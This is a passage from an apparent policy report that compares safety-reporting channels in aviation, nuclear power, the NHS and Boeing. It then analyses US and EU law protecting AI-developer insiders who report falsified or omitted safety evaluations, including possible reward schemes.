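The reporter therefore holds the only proof that she reported. She may need it if the FAA learns about her mistake from someone else. The FAA may then record a violation, but it won't fine her or suspend her licence if she sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when she should have noticed it. The violation must have been inadvertent and must not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. She must also have had no other violation on record in the previous five years.

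The FAA promises not to ask NASA for reports or use them in enforcement, and says nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management. NASA also bars its analysts from working for the FAA or an airline at the same time.

The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days. It now generally receives more than 10,000 a month and has collected over 2.3 million in total. In February 2026, a quieter month, it received 8,846 reports, including 4,695 from airline and air-taxi pilots and 260 from mechanics. NASA issued 36 alerts that month, but it cannot order anyone to act on them.

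The immunity offer probably accounts for many of these reports, since a pilot who has strayed from her assigned altitude protects herself by filing one. A mechanic who sees someone else falsify an inspection record gains nothing from the offer, because she has no violation of her own to excuse. If she also knowingly signed the false record, her violation was deliberate and the immunity does not apply.

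She might also expose herself by reporting. Knowingly falsifying aircraft records can be a federal crime. NASA tells people not to submit reports of crimes to ASRS, and it sends any it receives to the Justice Department and the FAA with the names still on them. She could easily conclude that a false inspection entry belongs in the system anyway, because the FAA lists maintenance and recordkeeping among the subjects it covers, and NASA's examples of excluded crimes are hijacking, bomb threats and drug running.

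Even if NASA treated an insider's report of a forged signature as routine, it would delete the name of the person accused, and the airline couldn't investigate the forgery without that name. Names aren't needed to fix a hazard such as a confusing taxiway, which an airport can repaint without knowing who got lost on it.

ASRS therefore can't serve as a channel for reports of deliberate falsification, although it could still help prevent some of it. If twenty mechanics reported that their schedules allow 40 minutes for a three-hour inspection, the FAA would have a good idea where to look for false entries, even though none of the mechanics had accused anyone.

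The 10-day limit also seems worth copying, because immunity without a deadline left the engineer in the earlier model with less to lose by waiting. A regulator could offer time-limited immunity to junior staff who falsified a test on a manager's orders, though it would then have to forgive deliberate wrongdoing, which the FAA refuses to do.

### The nuclear regulator's allegation programme

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) runs an allegation programme through which anyone can report suspected impropriety or inadequacy in the work it regulates. Its staff assess each claim. According to the NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report*, it received 261 allegations in 2024 about reactors, other users of nuclear material and their suppliers. An allegation typically contains one to three separate concerns.

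Wrongdoing was the largest category once falsification and counterfeit parts were included. The NRC defines it as a violation that is deliberate or shows careless disregard for the rules. But 48% of the wrongdoing concerns came from the companies, whose managers were officially reporting possible misconduct by their staff. The channel can carry reports of falsification, but its totals are weaker evidence about lone insiders than they first appear.

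Over the past five years, the NRC has substantiated about 22% of concerns about reactors and 47% of those about other nuclear materials. The rest were not necessarily false or malicious. A worker who saw one odd log entry may have been right to report it, even if the full records explained it.

In 1996 the NRC adopted a policy on the safety-conscious work environment. The NRC's *Safety Conscious Work Environment* describes this as a workplace that encourages employees to raise safety concerns, reviews those concerns promptly, resolves them according to their importance and gives timely feedback to whoever raised them. The NRC expects that employees will normally tell their employer about a concern before they tell the NRC, or at the same time. It considered calling this a duty but deleted that wording.

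In a "chilled" work environment, several people believe that managers discourage or suppress concerns. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) looks for signs of this at nuclear sites by counting anonymous allegations and those from people who work there. In 2024 the median operating site had three. Saint Lucie in Florida had 20, up from four in 2023, and Quad Cities in Illinois had 11, up from three, so the NRC examined both more closely.

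At the Saint Lucie nuclear plant, inspectors interviewed 12 people from engineering, maintenance, chemistry and radiation protection, and concluded that staff felt free to raise concerns. A separate team interviewed about 75 people in operations and found that senior managers' behaviour had created a chilled environment, in which most operators would not raise a nuclear safety concern through their chain of command. A regulator relying only on the first interviews would have missed the problem.

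At Quad Cities, inspectors met 179 people and judged the environment adequate, so a high allegation count apparently didn't indicate fear there as it had at the other plant. The threshold also can't detect plants where fear has silenced everyone. Seabrook, in New Hampshire, had only one onsite allegation in five years, which could reflect either trust or fear. Routine inspections partly fill this gap, because inspectors also interview workers at plants with few allegations. They are a real example of the unprompted inspections recommended in the models of intimidation.

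According to the NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received*, allegations about Saint Lucie from all outside sources fell from 21 in 2024 to three in 2025. The drop is more likely a sign of recovery than of workers giving up, because inspectors who interviewed 29 people in March 2025, mostly from operations, found no new problems.

The programme looks weaker once an employer has retaliated. By the end of April 2025 the NRC had not substantiated any of the retaliation complaints (which it calls discrimination concerns) that it received in 2024, although most of those that warranted investigation were still open. Only 41% of the reactor concerns passed its initial test, which requires facts suggesting that the employer punished the person at least partly for raising a safety issue. In 83% of the concerns that passed and had closed, the person withdrew before the NRC reached a conclusion. Some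 of these people may have settled with their employers or found other jobs.

### The false statements about Davis-Besse

In 2001 the NRC was worried about cracks in the nozzles that pass through the lids of some reactors, including Davis-Besse in Ohio. Its staff wanted Davis-Besse to shut down for inspection by the end of the year. The operator, a subsidiary of FirstEnergy, assured the NRC that earlier inspections showed it was safe to keep running into 2002, and the NRC accepted a compromise date in February. Workers then discovered that coolant leaking through a cracked nozzle had corroded a hole in the lid. Only a thin steel lining was still holding in the reactor's pressure.

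In January 2006 prosecutors announced charges against two former employees and a former contractor. According to the Department of Justice, the three men falsely wrote that engineers had been able to inspect certain areas of the lid and had completed certain corrosion checks. Two of the men also supplied real photographs with captions that falsely suggested inspectors had a generally good view of the lid.

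The NRC fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million, its largest fine at the time, partly for deliberately giving the agency inaccurate and incomplete information (NRC 2006). The company then agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution (EHS Today, *FirstEnergy Fined $28 Million for Hiding Davis-Besse Damage from NRC*). A jury convicted one employee, David Geisen, and acquitted a contractor, Rodney Cook. Geisen was sentenced to four months of home confinement and three years of probation (Department of Justice, *Former FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company Employee Sentenced for Lying*, 2008).

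EHS Today called the third man, Andrew Siemaszko, the "whistleblower" in the case, although prosecutors had charged him with helping to write the false statements. He said his managers had rejected his calls to clean the reactor and wrongly fired him, according to The Vindicator's *Nuke plant owners agree to $28M fine*. A separate jury later convicted him. If his account of the cleaning is right, he was both an objector and an accomplice, like Ivor Meredith at Kingspan. Other engineers in that position might conclude from his conviction that they should keep quiet.

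The NRC could have ordered the reactor to shut down, but it relied on the company's own letters to decide whether that was necessary. While the company was writing those letters, anyone at the plant could have reported concerns to the NRC through its allegation programme.

### Guardians in England's National Health Service

Helene Donnelly, a nurse at Stafford Hospital in the late 2000s, reported that senior nurses were telling staff to falsify emergency department waiting times so that the hospital would seem to meet a four-hour target. She complained repeatedly, colleagues threatened her, and she eventually left. Robert Francis, who led the public inquiry into poor care at the hospital, proposed in a 2015 review that every National Health Service (NHS) organisation appoint someone staff could take such concerns to.

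A Freedom to Speak Up guardian usually works for the organisation whose staff she helps. She listens to a concern, passes it to someone who can investigate, and checks that the person who raised it gets an answer and does not suffer for it. She can go to the chief executive or the board, but she cannot order anyone to fix the problem.

The guardians handled about 7,000 cases in the year to March 2018, more than 32,000 in the year to March 2024, and about 38,000 the year after. In 2023–24, roughly a fifth of cases involved patient safety or the quality of care, and a larger share involved how colleagues behaved. About one case in ten was anonymous. In about 4% of cases, guardians recorded that the person had suffered for speaking up.

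That 4% is hardly comparable with the 49% of US employees who perceived retaliation in the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's survey. Guardians record what people tell them while a case is open, so they can miss later retaliation, such as a promotion denied a year afterwards. Staff who expect severe retaliation may also never approach a guardian.

In 2022 Aled Jones and colleagues published an evaluation based on interviews with guardians and detailed studies of six NHS organisations. They found that the role varied greatly between organisations. Some guardians did it alongside another job, with little or no protected time. These guardians can respond to people who come to them but have little chance to look for wards where nobody comes forward.

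The annual survey of NHS staff suggests that the scheme has not convinced many staff that speaking up will lead to action. In 2024 about 62% said they felt safe to speak up about anything that concerned them, but only about half were confident that their organisation would address a concern. Guardians can do more to make staff feel safe than to make them confident of a response, because they control how they treat the person who speaks up but not what managers do about the problem.

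In July 2025 Penny Dash, who had reviewed England's patient-safety bodies for the government, recommended closing the national office that trains and supports the guardians, and the government accepted. Local guardians were to stay, but the scheme would lose the only part that did not belong to the guardians' employers.

### Boeing's reporting system

In a 2016 internal survey at Boeing, 39% of the respondents who checked aircraft on the FAA's behalf perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Boeing then introduced a reporting system called Speak Up.

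Congress told the FAA to convene a panel of experts on Boeing's safety culture. The panel reported in February 2024, seven weeks after a door plug blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. It had interviewed more than 250 people and found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees over safety. Many employees were unsure which reporting system to use or how it worked, and they doubted that it would protect them from retaliation.

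The experts also looked at the Boeing employees who certify aircraft for the FAA. These employees resemble embedded evaluators, except that the manufacturer pays them. Boeing had reorganised their management to make them more independent. The experts thought this had helped, but that managers could still punish these employees through their pay or by moving them up the furlough list.

A trainee would probably hear about Speak Up in her first week, but she might still be afraid to upset the people who decide her pay. DeMott, in *Whistleblowers*, argues that employees should see less risk in reporting internally if the company credibly promises confidentiality and assigns the case to investigators organisationally distant from the accused. She also cites Tyler Shultz's description of Theranos as split between a "carpeted world" of executives and a "tiled world" of laboratories. The experts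 found a similar gap at Boeing, where executives could sincerely believe in a reporting system that factory workers avoided.

Boeing said its Speak Up channel received more than six times as many reports in the first two months of 2024 as in the same months of 2023. Employees may have trusted the channel more, or the accident may have made them notice more problems.

One incident that spring suggests internal reporting can expose fabricated evidence. A worker on the 787 noticed something odd about a required test where the wings join the body, and told his manager. Boeing found that several people had recorded the test as complete without doing it, and informed the FAA. Because the worker went to his manager, as most employees do, the case is better evidence about that manager than about Speak Up.

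In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing about $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged that a certifying employee at Boeing had found that a 737 MAX did not meet the standards, and that another Boeing employee had pressed him to approve it anyway so that the company could deliver it on schedule.

### Why more reports can be a good sign

In 2020 Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch published the main study of company hotlines, using more than a million internal reports from a firm that runs hotlines for US companies. Companies whose employees reported more later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines and settlements. A one-standard-deviation increase in reports (roughly the difference between an average company and one in the top sixth) was associated with about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and 20% lower settlements over three years.

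Suppose two companies each have 100 problems. Employees report 60 of them at the first company and 10 at the second, and each company fixes half of the reported problems. The first has 70 problems left and the second has 95, but the first looks six times worse if they are judged by the number of reports. A board that rewarded managers for a low count would give them an incentive to discourage reports.

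Stubben and Welch could not assign hotline use at random, and good management could both encourage reports and prevent lawsuits. Most hotline reports also concern personnel matters, which a company could handle well while ignoring a falsified test. The study is stronger evidence that a high number of reports is a good sign than that hotline use prevents lawsuits.

The NRC treats a high number of reports as a possible warning, but the reports it counts are made to an outside body. A worker who tells her manager presumably hopes he will listen, while one who goes to the regulator may have lost that hope. Comparing internal and external counts is therefore more informative than looking at either alone. At Saint Lucie, the NRC had a significant rise in discrimination concerns while the plant's own programme had none, which suggests that employees did not trust the plant to handle them.

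DeMott points out that a report managers ignore can still become valuable documentation when investigators later reconstruct what went wrong. Employees at a company with a poor hotline may therefore do some good by using it, if they also keep their own record of what they reported.

### How the channels compare

| Channel | Who receives the report | Anonymity | Feedback to the reporter | Power to act |
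| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ASRS | NASA, which is separate from the regulator and the industry | NASA deletes names, except in reports of crimes and accidents | A receipt and sometimes a telephone call | None beyond sending alerts |
| NRC allegations | The regulator | The NRC accepts anonymous reports and tries to protect names | The NRC tells people the outcome if it knows who they are | Can inspect, fine and shut a plant |
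| NHS guardians | Usually an employee of the same organisation | Mostly confidential, with about one case in ten anonymous | The guardian follows the case up with the person | None beyond going to the board |
| Company hotlines | The company, often through a contractor | Usually available, but employees may not believe in it | Varies by company | The company can fix the problem at once if managers are willing |

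NASA protects reporters by leaving itself no way to contact them, which works when a single report is enough, such as one about a confusing runway sign. It would work badly for a report of a falsified test, because an investigator would have questions for the reporter. Some company hotlines avoid this problem by giving an anonymous reporter a case number and password, so that she can read and answer questions without revealing her name. An information escrow would need a similar way to question reporters in order to check whether two reports match.

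The NRC does not publish allegation counts for most small users of nuclear material, because even a total could make it easier for an employer with few workers to guess who had complained.

A reporting channel's power to act matters more for deliberate falsification than for honest mistakes. An airport that learns its signs are confusing has good reason to fix them, but a company that forged a test already knows about the problem and has decided not to act. An internal channel can still work if the forgers are junior, as they seem to have been on the 787. If the managers who receive the reports are involved, as at Celotex, the insider needs an outside body that can demand the raw files.

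That body can be a merger partner instead of a regulator. An anonymous letter-writer told the German company Fresenius, which had agreed to buy the US drugmaker Akorn, that Akorn was breaking regulatory rules, including those on quality assurance. DeMott notes that a report to a merger partner falls outside the usual models of whistleblowing. But Fresenius had billions of dollars at stake and a contractual right to investigate, and in 2018 a Delaware court allowed it to abandon the purchase.

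## The law that covers AI insiders

Suppose an evaluator at a large AI developer runs twelve tests of whether a new model would help someone make a biological weapon, and the model fails three. The developer then publishes a system card that describes only the nine passes and concludes that the risk is low. Where the evaluator works largely determines whether the omission breaks the law, whether the law protects someone in her job, whom she may report it to, and what she could recover if the company fired her.

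### California's SB 53

Many of the largest developers are based in California, so the most important statute is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). When a large frontier developer (revenue above $500 million a year) releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, which it can do in a system card. The statute also bans any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from a model or about how the developer manages that risk. The card in the example probably breaks this ban, because a reader who knew about the three failures might well reject its conclusion.

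The developer could reply that a summary need not list every test. It could also argue that the three tests were faulty, since the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Or it could say that it removed the results for safety reasons, because a failed bioweapons test may show an attacker what to ask. But a developer that redacts a document must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. An unmarked omission is therefore harder to defend than a marked one, and the evaluator should check the card for a redaction note before concluding anything.

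Whether omitting failed tests breaks this law also depends on what the tests measured. A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. If the three failed tests had shown that the model encourages suicidal users to harm themselves, omitting the tests would not break this law, however many people used the product.

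SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The evaluator almost certainly qualifies. The colleague who drew the card's charts probably does not, and neither does an evaluator from an outside firm, because she is not the developer's employee.

Under SB 53, a covered employee may report to the state's attorney-general, a federal authority, anyone with authority over her, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists or outside safety groups, whatever the employee tells them. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers whom it accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*.

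The evaluator needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB 53's transparency rules. The second ground suits false safety evidence well because she only has to show that the card probably misleads readers about a catastrophic risk, not that the model is likely to kill 50 people.

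A developer may not make or enforce a contract or policy that prevents a covered employee from making such a report. So neither her confidentiality agreement nor any non-disparagement agreement can stop her from telling the attorney-general about the failed tests, though either could still bind her if she spoke to a newspaper. SB 53 does not mention former employees, so it is unclear how much it helps people who have already left.

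Large developers must run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The reporting employee gets a monthly update on the investigation, and the company's officers and directors see the reports and responses at least once a quarter, except those that accuse them. That exception doesn't cover ordinary managers, so the head of evaluations who cut the failures from the card might still help investigate the employee's complaint. The monthly updates should reassure employees who expect to be ignored, but a company could also use them to keep an employee waiting, as Arconic's reply kept Colin Southgate waiting.

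If the company dismisses her, she must show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. For example, if she lost her job in a round of 200 redundancies, the company would need strong evidence that it would have chosen her even if she had not made the report. A judge can order temporary relief if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law, and the order stays in force during an appeal. If she wins, the court can also make the company pay her lawyer's fees.

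These rules are generous, but employees had the same burden of proof on paper under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and still lost nearly all their early cases. SB 53's whistleblower section has no formula for lost pay or shares and leaves that to other state law. Ganz and Koch (2026) report in *AI Whistleblowing Law* that, according to self-reported data, median pay for engineers at Anthropic is about $557,000 a year, of which 44% to 57% is equity. They think courts would probably compensate a whistleblower for lost equity, but they want the law to require it explicitly.

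### The late amendments

Early drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. The San Francisco Public Press reports that amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025, shortly before the bill passed, narrowed this protection to employees in risk-related jobs. The change excluded contractors, who often outnumber employees in the AI industry. The final version also cut the fine for catastrophic incidents from $10 million to $1 million and dropped the third-party audits that would have checked whether companies followed their own safety plans.

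The amendments disappointed several early supporters. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that campaigns for transparency, said a whistleblower would now need "a crystal ball" to show how much damage a risk would cause. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists a large coalition behind the bill, including Anthropic, but notes that some advocates may not have had time to update their positions after the amendments.

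The San Francisco Public Press also argues that the law mostly protects people only after someone has been hurt, but this looks like a misreading. The law's list of incidents, most of which involve death or injury, determines which employees it covers. An employee whose job is to assess the risk of such incidents can report a danger before one happens. Rosenberg's objection is fairer, though it applies to people who report a danger, not those who report a misleading system card.

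California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, also fills much of the gap. According to METR, it protects all employees based in California who reasonably believe that their employer has broken a state or federal law, including SB 53. They can report to a government agency, a supervisor or a colleague with the authority to investigate. The colleague who drew the charts could report the omission too. She would lack protection only if she reported a danger that didn't involve breaking a law.

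The general law, section 1102.5, also expressly protects reports that are part of someone's duties, while SB 53's own whistleblower section doesn't address whether they are protected. Evaluators are particularly likely to need this protection, because an evaluator's first report may simply be the test results she sent to her manager as part of her job. Ganz and Koch warn that an employer could deny that this "duty speech" was whistleblowing on the grounds that she was only doing her job.

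In cases of false safety evidence, the amendments harmed outside evaluators much more than employees, who were harmed less than the critics suggest. Outside evaluators may be the only people who see a failed test without depending on the developer for a salary.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version as a compromise. He told the San Francisco Public Press that if too many people qualified, many more might use the protections unfairly, and that companies were worried about trade secrets and bad publicity. SB 53 never protected leaks to the press, where this argument would be strong. Reports to the attorney-general are exempt from California's public-records law, and he must consider trade secrets before he shares a report. It is hard to see why a contractor's confidential report would do more damage than an employee's.

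Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said it was a "very bold new step" to protect reports about practices that may not be illegal. Laws for aviation, cars and railways already protected such reports, and covered contractors as well. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) lists among SB 53's strengths its protection of internal reports and its requirement that companies tell employees about their rights.

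### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027, and METR describes both as broadly similar to SB 53. In the European Union, the AI Act sets the safety rules, and the Whistleblower Directive has covered reports of breaches since August 2026. The table applies these laws to the evaluator, assuming she works where each law applies.

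| | New York | Illinois | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is the omission a violation? | Probably, under rules like California's | Probably, under rules like California's | Yes, if the regulator's version also omits the failures |
| Who has protection? | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | Employees, with extra routes for those in risk-related jobs | Employees, former employees, contractors and suppliers' staff |
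| Who can receive the report? | A supervisor or public body | The attorney-general, the state emergency agency, a federal authority or a manager, and possibly anyone | The company or a regulator, and in some cases the public |
| What can she recover? | Her job and lost pay | Her job and lost pay | Full compensation under national law |

New York relies on its general whistleblower law to protect AI employees. That law covers anyone who reasonably believes that an employer's conduct poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", so the evaluator would not have to link the failed tests to 50 deaths. An evaluator working as an individual contractor is also better off in New York than in California.

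Illinois's SB 315 amends the state's general whistleblower law to forbid retaliation for reporting a violation in good faith. The amendment doesn't specify who must receive the report, so METR thinks it may protect someone who goes to the press. Ganz and Koch advise against asking for that protection elsewhere in the US because they consider it unprecedented there, though Illinois could become a precedent if its courts agree with METR.

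From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor will check whether the developer followed its framework and published the required summaries, but not whether its models are safe. The developer must hand over all material the audit reasonably requires, which could include the three failed tests. Such an audit would let the evaluator answer questions without having made a complaint, as unprompted inspections do in the models of intimidation.

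Under the EU's rules, the regulator may see safety information that the public doesn't. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice must send the AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, a report that justifies why the model's risks are acceptable. They publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce the risks. The AI Office could know about the three failures even though the public card omits them, and the evaluator may have no way to find out whether it does. If the developer misled the AI Office, it could be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

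An insider can report to the AI Office through its online tool, launched in November 2025. The tool accepts anonymous reports and lets officials ask follow-up questions without learning who she is. Under the Directive, a regulator must acknowledge a report within seven days and normally give feedback within three months. She may go public if the regulator takes no appropriate action in that time, or immediately in an emergency.

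An evaluator in San Francisco can use the tool too, but the Directive protects only people whose contracts fall under EU law. SB 53 also does not list the AI Office among the recipients of protected reports. She would be safer if she also reported to California's attorney-general.

### False claims to investors and the government

US securities law may already reward insiders who report false safety evidence that misleads investors. A company, whether listed or private, may not mislead investors about "material" facts when it sells shares. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

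Suppose the developer is raising $5 billion and cites the system card as proof that its new model is ready for release. If the three failures are likely to delay the release by six months, hiding them could well be securities fraud. If the failures would affect neither the release nor sales, investors may have no grounds for complaint, even though the public does.

A case about AI safety would have little precedent. The SEC has settled charges against two investment advisers for "AI washing", or exaggerating their use of AI, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Those charges did not concern whether a model was dangerous.

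The law on silencing people is clearer. SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone from impeding people who want to tell the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In 2015 the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 over a confidentiality form, even though the SEC knew of no employee the form had silenced. The rule also covers private companies. Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, paid $225,000 in 2023 because its severance agreements made departing employees give up their right to an SEC reward.

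The evaluator could therefore send the failed tests to the SEC despite her confidentiality agreement, if she believed the company was deceiving investors. Her report could also qualify for the SEC's reward programme. If the company dismissed her for reporting, she could claim double back pay. But she would have to contact the SEC before the company retaliated, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that this protection does not cover people who have reported only within their company.

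She might also be able to bring a qui tam suit if the government had bought the model. The Department of Defense announced partnerships with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. To win, she would have to show that the developer's false safety claims mattered to the government's decision to pay, which would be much easier if the contract required the tests.

### The federal bill

Congress has been considering a law specifically for AI insiders since 15 May 2025, when Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025). The bill is S. 1792 in the Senate and H.R. 3460 in the House. Under it, an insider could warn Congress, the Justice Department or her own boss. If the company retaliated, she could win back her job and receive double back pay, according to Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

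The bill covers reports of security weaknesses that could let outsiders steal AI technology, violations of federal law related to AI, and failures to respond properly to a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that this standard is the bill's main strength, because many of the worst risks from AI are not yet illegal. The bill would also stop companies from forcing employees to agree in advance to private arbitration.

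However, the standard fits the test case less well than California's. No federal law yet requires developers to publish their safety results, so leaving three failures out of a system card would not obviously violate federal law related to AI. The evaluator would have to argue that the failures revealed a substantial and specific danger. That could be difficult if the model has other safeguards, whereas in California she could simply report that the card was misleading.

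It is also unclear how much the bill helps outside evaluators. Legal 500 reports that the bill already covers independent contractors, but Sayidali and colleagues say a later version added them. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons introduced that version in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, a sensible choice because Congress treats the defence bill as one it must pass.

Ganz and Koch propose further changes, which could apply to state laws as well:

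- Protect outside evaluation firms and their staff.
- Compensate whistleblowers for lost equity.
- Let foreign employees stay in the country while they pursue a claim.
- Make managers who retaliate criminally liable.
- Set fines for retaliation as a share of the company's revenue.

The visa proposal addresses the loss of the right to stay in the country, which money can't easily make up for. An employee on a sponsored work visa usually has up to 60 days after a dismissal to find a new sponsor or another legal way to stay, and few courts could decide a retaliation claim that quickly.

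The bill has support from both parties, and 22 groups have sent a letter backing it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. But by mid-September 2026, the House had only a week left before its midterm election break, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Everett and Gold (2026) called the window for AI legislation "essentially shut" in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*. Later that month, Grassley tried to pass his bill by unanimous consent, which any single senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500.

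Democrats have since won majorities in both chambers, which take effect in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, so Grassley and his allies would have to reintroduce theirs. Judging by *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the bill's best chance before January is probably the defence bill, which lawmakers were still negotiating in late November.

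### If federal law overrides the states

Congress could also weaken insiders' existing protection. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would override for three years state laws on how companies build AI models. Trahan's office said the draft would move the frontier safety rules of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Generally applicable state laws on privacy, consumer protection and civil rights would remain in force.

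SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. If Congress overrode SB 53's ban on misleading statements without replacing it, leaving failures out of a system card might no longer break any law aimed at AI developers. California's general whistleblower law might survive, but the evaluator would have no SB 53 violation to report. If Congress instead required accurate safety reports, the general law would protect her when she reported a breach, because it also covers violations of federal law.

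A federal ban on misleading safety claims could therefore matter to her as much as a whistleblower clause. The draft was later split into 11 bills, and its safety rules are now in the FRONTIER Act. That act would require developers to publish information about their models, report incidents and undergo independent review. Trahan has been reworking the bill so that it overrides only less strict state laws, according to a Politico report cited by Lau, Frame and colleagues.

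President Trump has also tried to limit state AI laws without Congress by signing an order that directs federal agencies to challenge them and potentially withhold funds from the states (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). An executive order can't repeal a state law, so SB 53 remains in force unless Congress or a court overrides it. But an evaluator who expects a long legal fight may be less willing to rely on the law.

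### What a reward under SB 53 would be worth

Neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill pays rewards. Suppose California gave whistleblowers 20% of any fine under SB 53. In the basic model, the engineer has a 60% chance of losing $1.5 million, an expected loss of $0.9 million, and her report has a 10% chance of leading to a sanction.

The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, so her 20% share for one violation could not exceed $200,000. At a 10% chance of receiving it, her expected reward would be $20,000, or about 2% of her expected loss. Even a guaranteed 30% share of the maximum fine would cover only a third of that loss. With a 20% share and a 10% chance, the fines would have to exceed $45 million for money alone to persuade her.

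A loss of $1.5 million is less than three years' income at the median pay for Anthropic engineers, and the result holds with a smaller loss. If the engineer instead spent 1.1 years out of work, the average in Dey and colleagues' sample, and then found an equally good job, she would lose about $613,000. At a 60% chance of retaliation, her expected loss would be $368,000, still 18 times the value of the reward.

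Larger penalties would change the result. The draft Great American AI Act included penalties of up to $1 million a day (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The table assumes a 20% reward and a 10% chance of a sanction throughout, although the EU pays no such reward. The engineer's expected loss, for comparison with each expected reward, is $0.9 million.

| Penalty | Total penalty | Reward | Expected reward |
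| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $0.2 million | $0.02 million |
| SB 53, ten violations | $10 million | $2 million | $0.2 million |
| Federal draft, 90 days | $90 million | $18 million | $1.8 million |
| EU maximum, turnover of $5 billion | $150 million | $30 million | $3 million |

A reward for each violation would also give an insider a reason to wait. SB 53 does not specify how to count violations, so a court might count a misleading card once or count every later document that repeats its claims. If each repetition could raise the reward by as much as $200,000, an insider who cared only about money would let the company keep repeating the claims. Copying the SEC's rule that penalties must exceed $1 million would create a different problem, because a single violation of SB 53 could never qualify.

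Only the attorney-general can sue for these fines, so an SB 53 whistleblower, unlike one under the False Claims Act, would get nothing if the government did not act. Ganz and Koch point out that agencies need technical expertise to assess reports about AI. An office without that expertise might pursue missing documents and avoid disputes over whether a test was representative, so the chance of a sanction for misleading evidence could be well below 10%.

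### Whether to pay for AI safety reports

Rewards are easier to justify for AI than for many other workplace dangers, because a dangerous model mostly threatens strangers, and well-paid employees lose a lot of money if they are fired. A large reward would help employees find lawyers willing to work for a share of it. The court rulings that raised False Claims Act rewards apparently did not attract weaker cases.

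But most of those suits were about money, and a false bill is fairly easy to recognise. A reward could encourage AI evaluators to report honest disagreements about a test as deception, and a small state office could struggle to tell the difference. A reward might also tempt employees to gather more confidential material than they need, such as details of how to defeat a model's safeguards.

A $20,000 reward would be a particularly poor compromise because it is too small to make up for a lost career but could still make a report look mercenary. In Fiorin's experiment in Afghanistan, offering money reduced reports when a colleague might suffer for them. At a small AI developer, a report about a misleading system card could easily identify the colleague who edited it.

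Covering the losses of people who report would make more sense. A fund that fully replaced the engineer's lost earnings would cost $0.9 million on average, the same as the expected reward she would need. But the fund would pay her when she lost her job, while a reward depends on whether the attorney-general wins. An honest employee would therefore have less to fear if her suspicion turned out to be wrong. The fund would also give people little reason to make false reports if it paid only for actual losses.

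Small private funds for whistleblowers already exist. METR lists a legal defence fund, run by LASST, that helps AI safety whistleblowers with lawyers' fees and other legal expenses. Replacing several years of an AI engineer's pay would require far more money. A state could raise some of it from the fines, but the maximum fine of $1 million per violation would barely cover one engineer's expected loss.

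## What has happened to insiders at AI developers

Insiders have seldom alleged that an AI developer's safety evidence was false, so courts have had little chance to apply these laws to such cases. Nobody appears to have proven an insider's claim that a developer fabricated safety evidence. Most insiders who have gone public have accused their employer of breaking a commitment or warned in general terms that the technology is dangerous.

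### Claims of false evidence

The closest allegation comes from Devin Kim, an engineer who joined Elon Musk's company xAI in 2024 and worked on its chatbot, Grok. In June 2026 he sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, in a California court. According to Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?*, he alleges that his supervisor, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, misrepresented metrics for a model called Grok Code 1 to avoid an audit that EU rules required. Kim says in the complaint that Musk eventually had to intervene.

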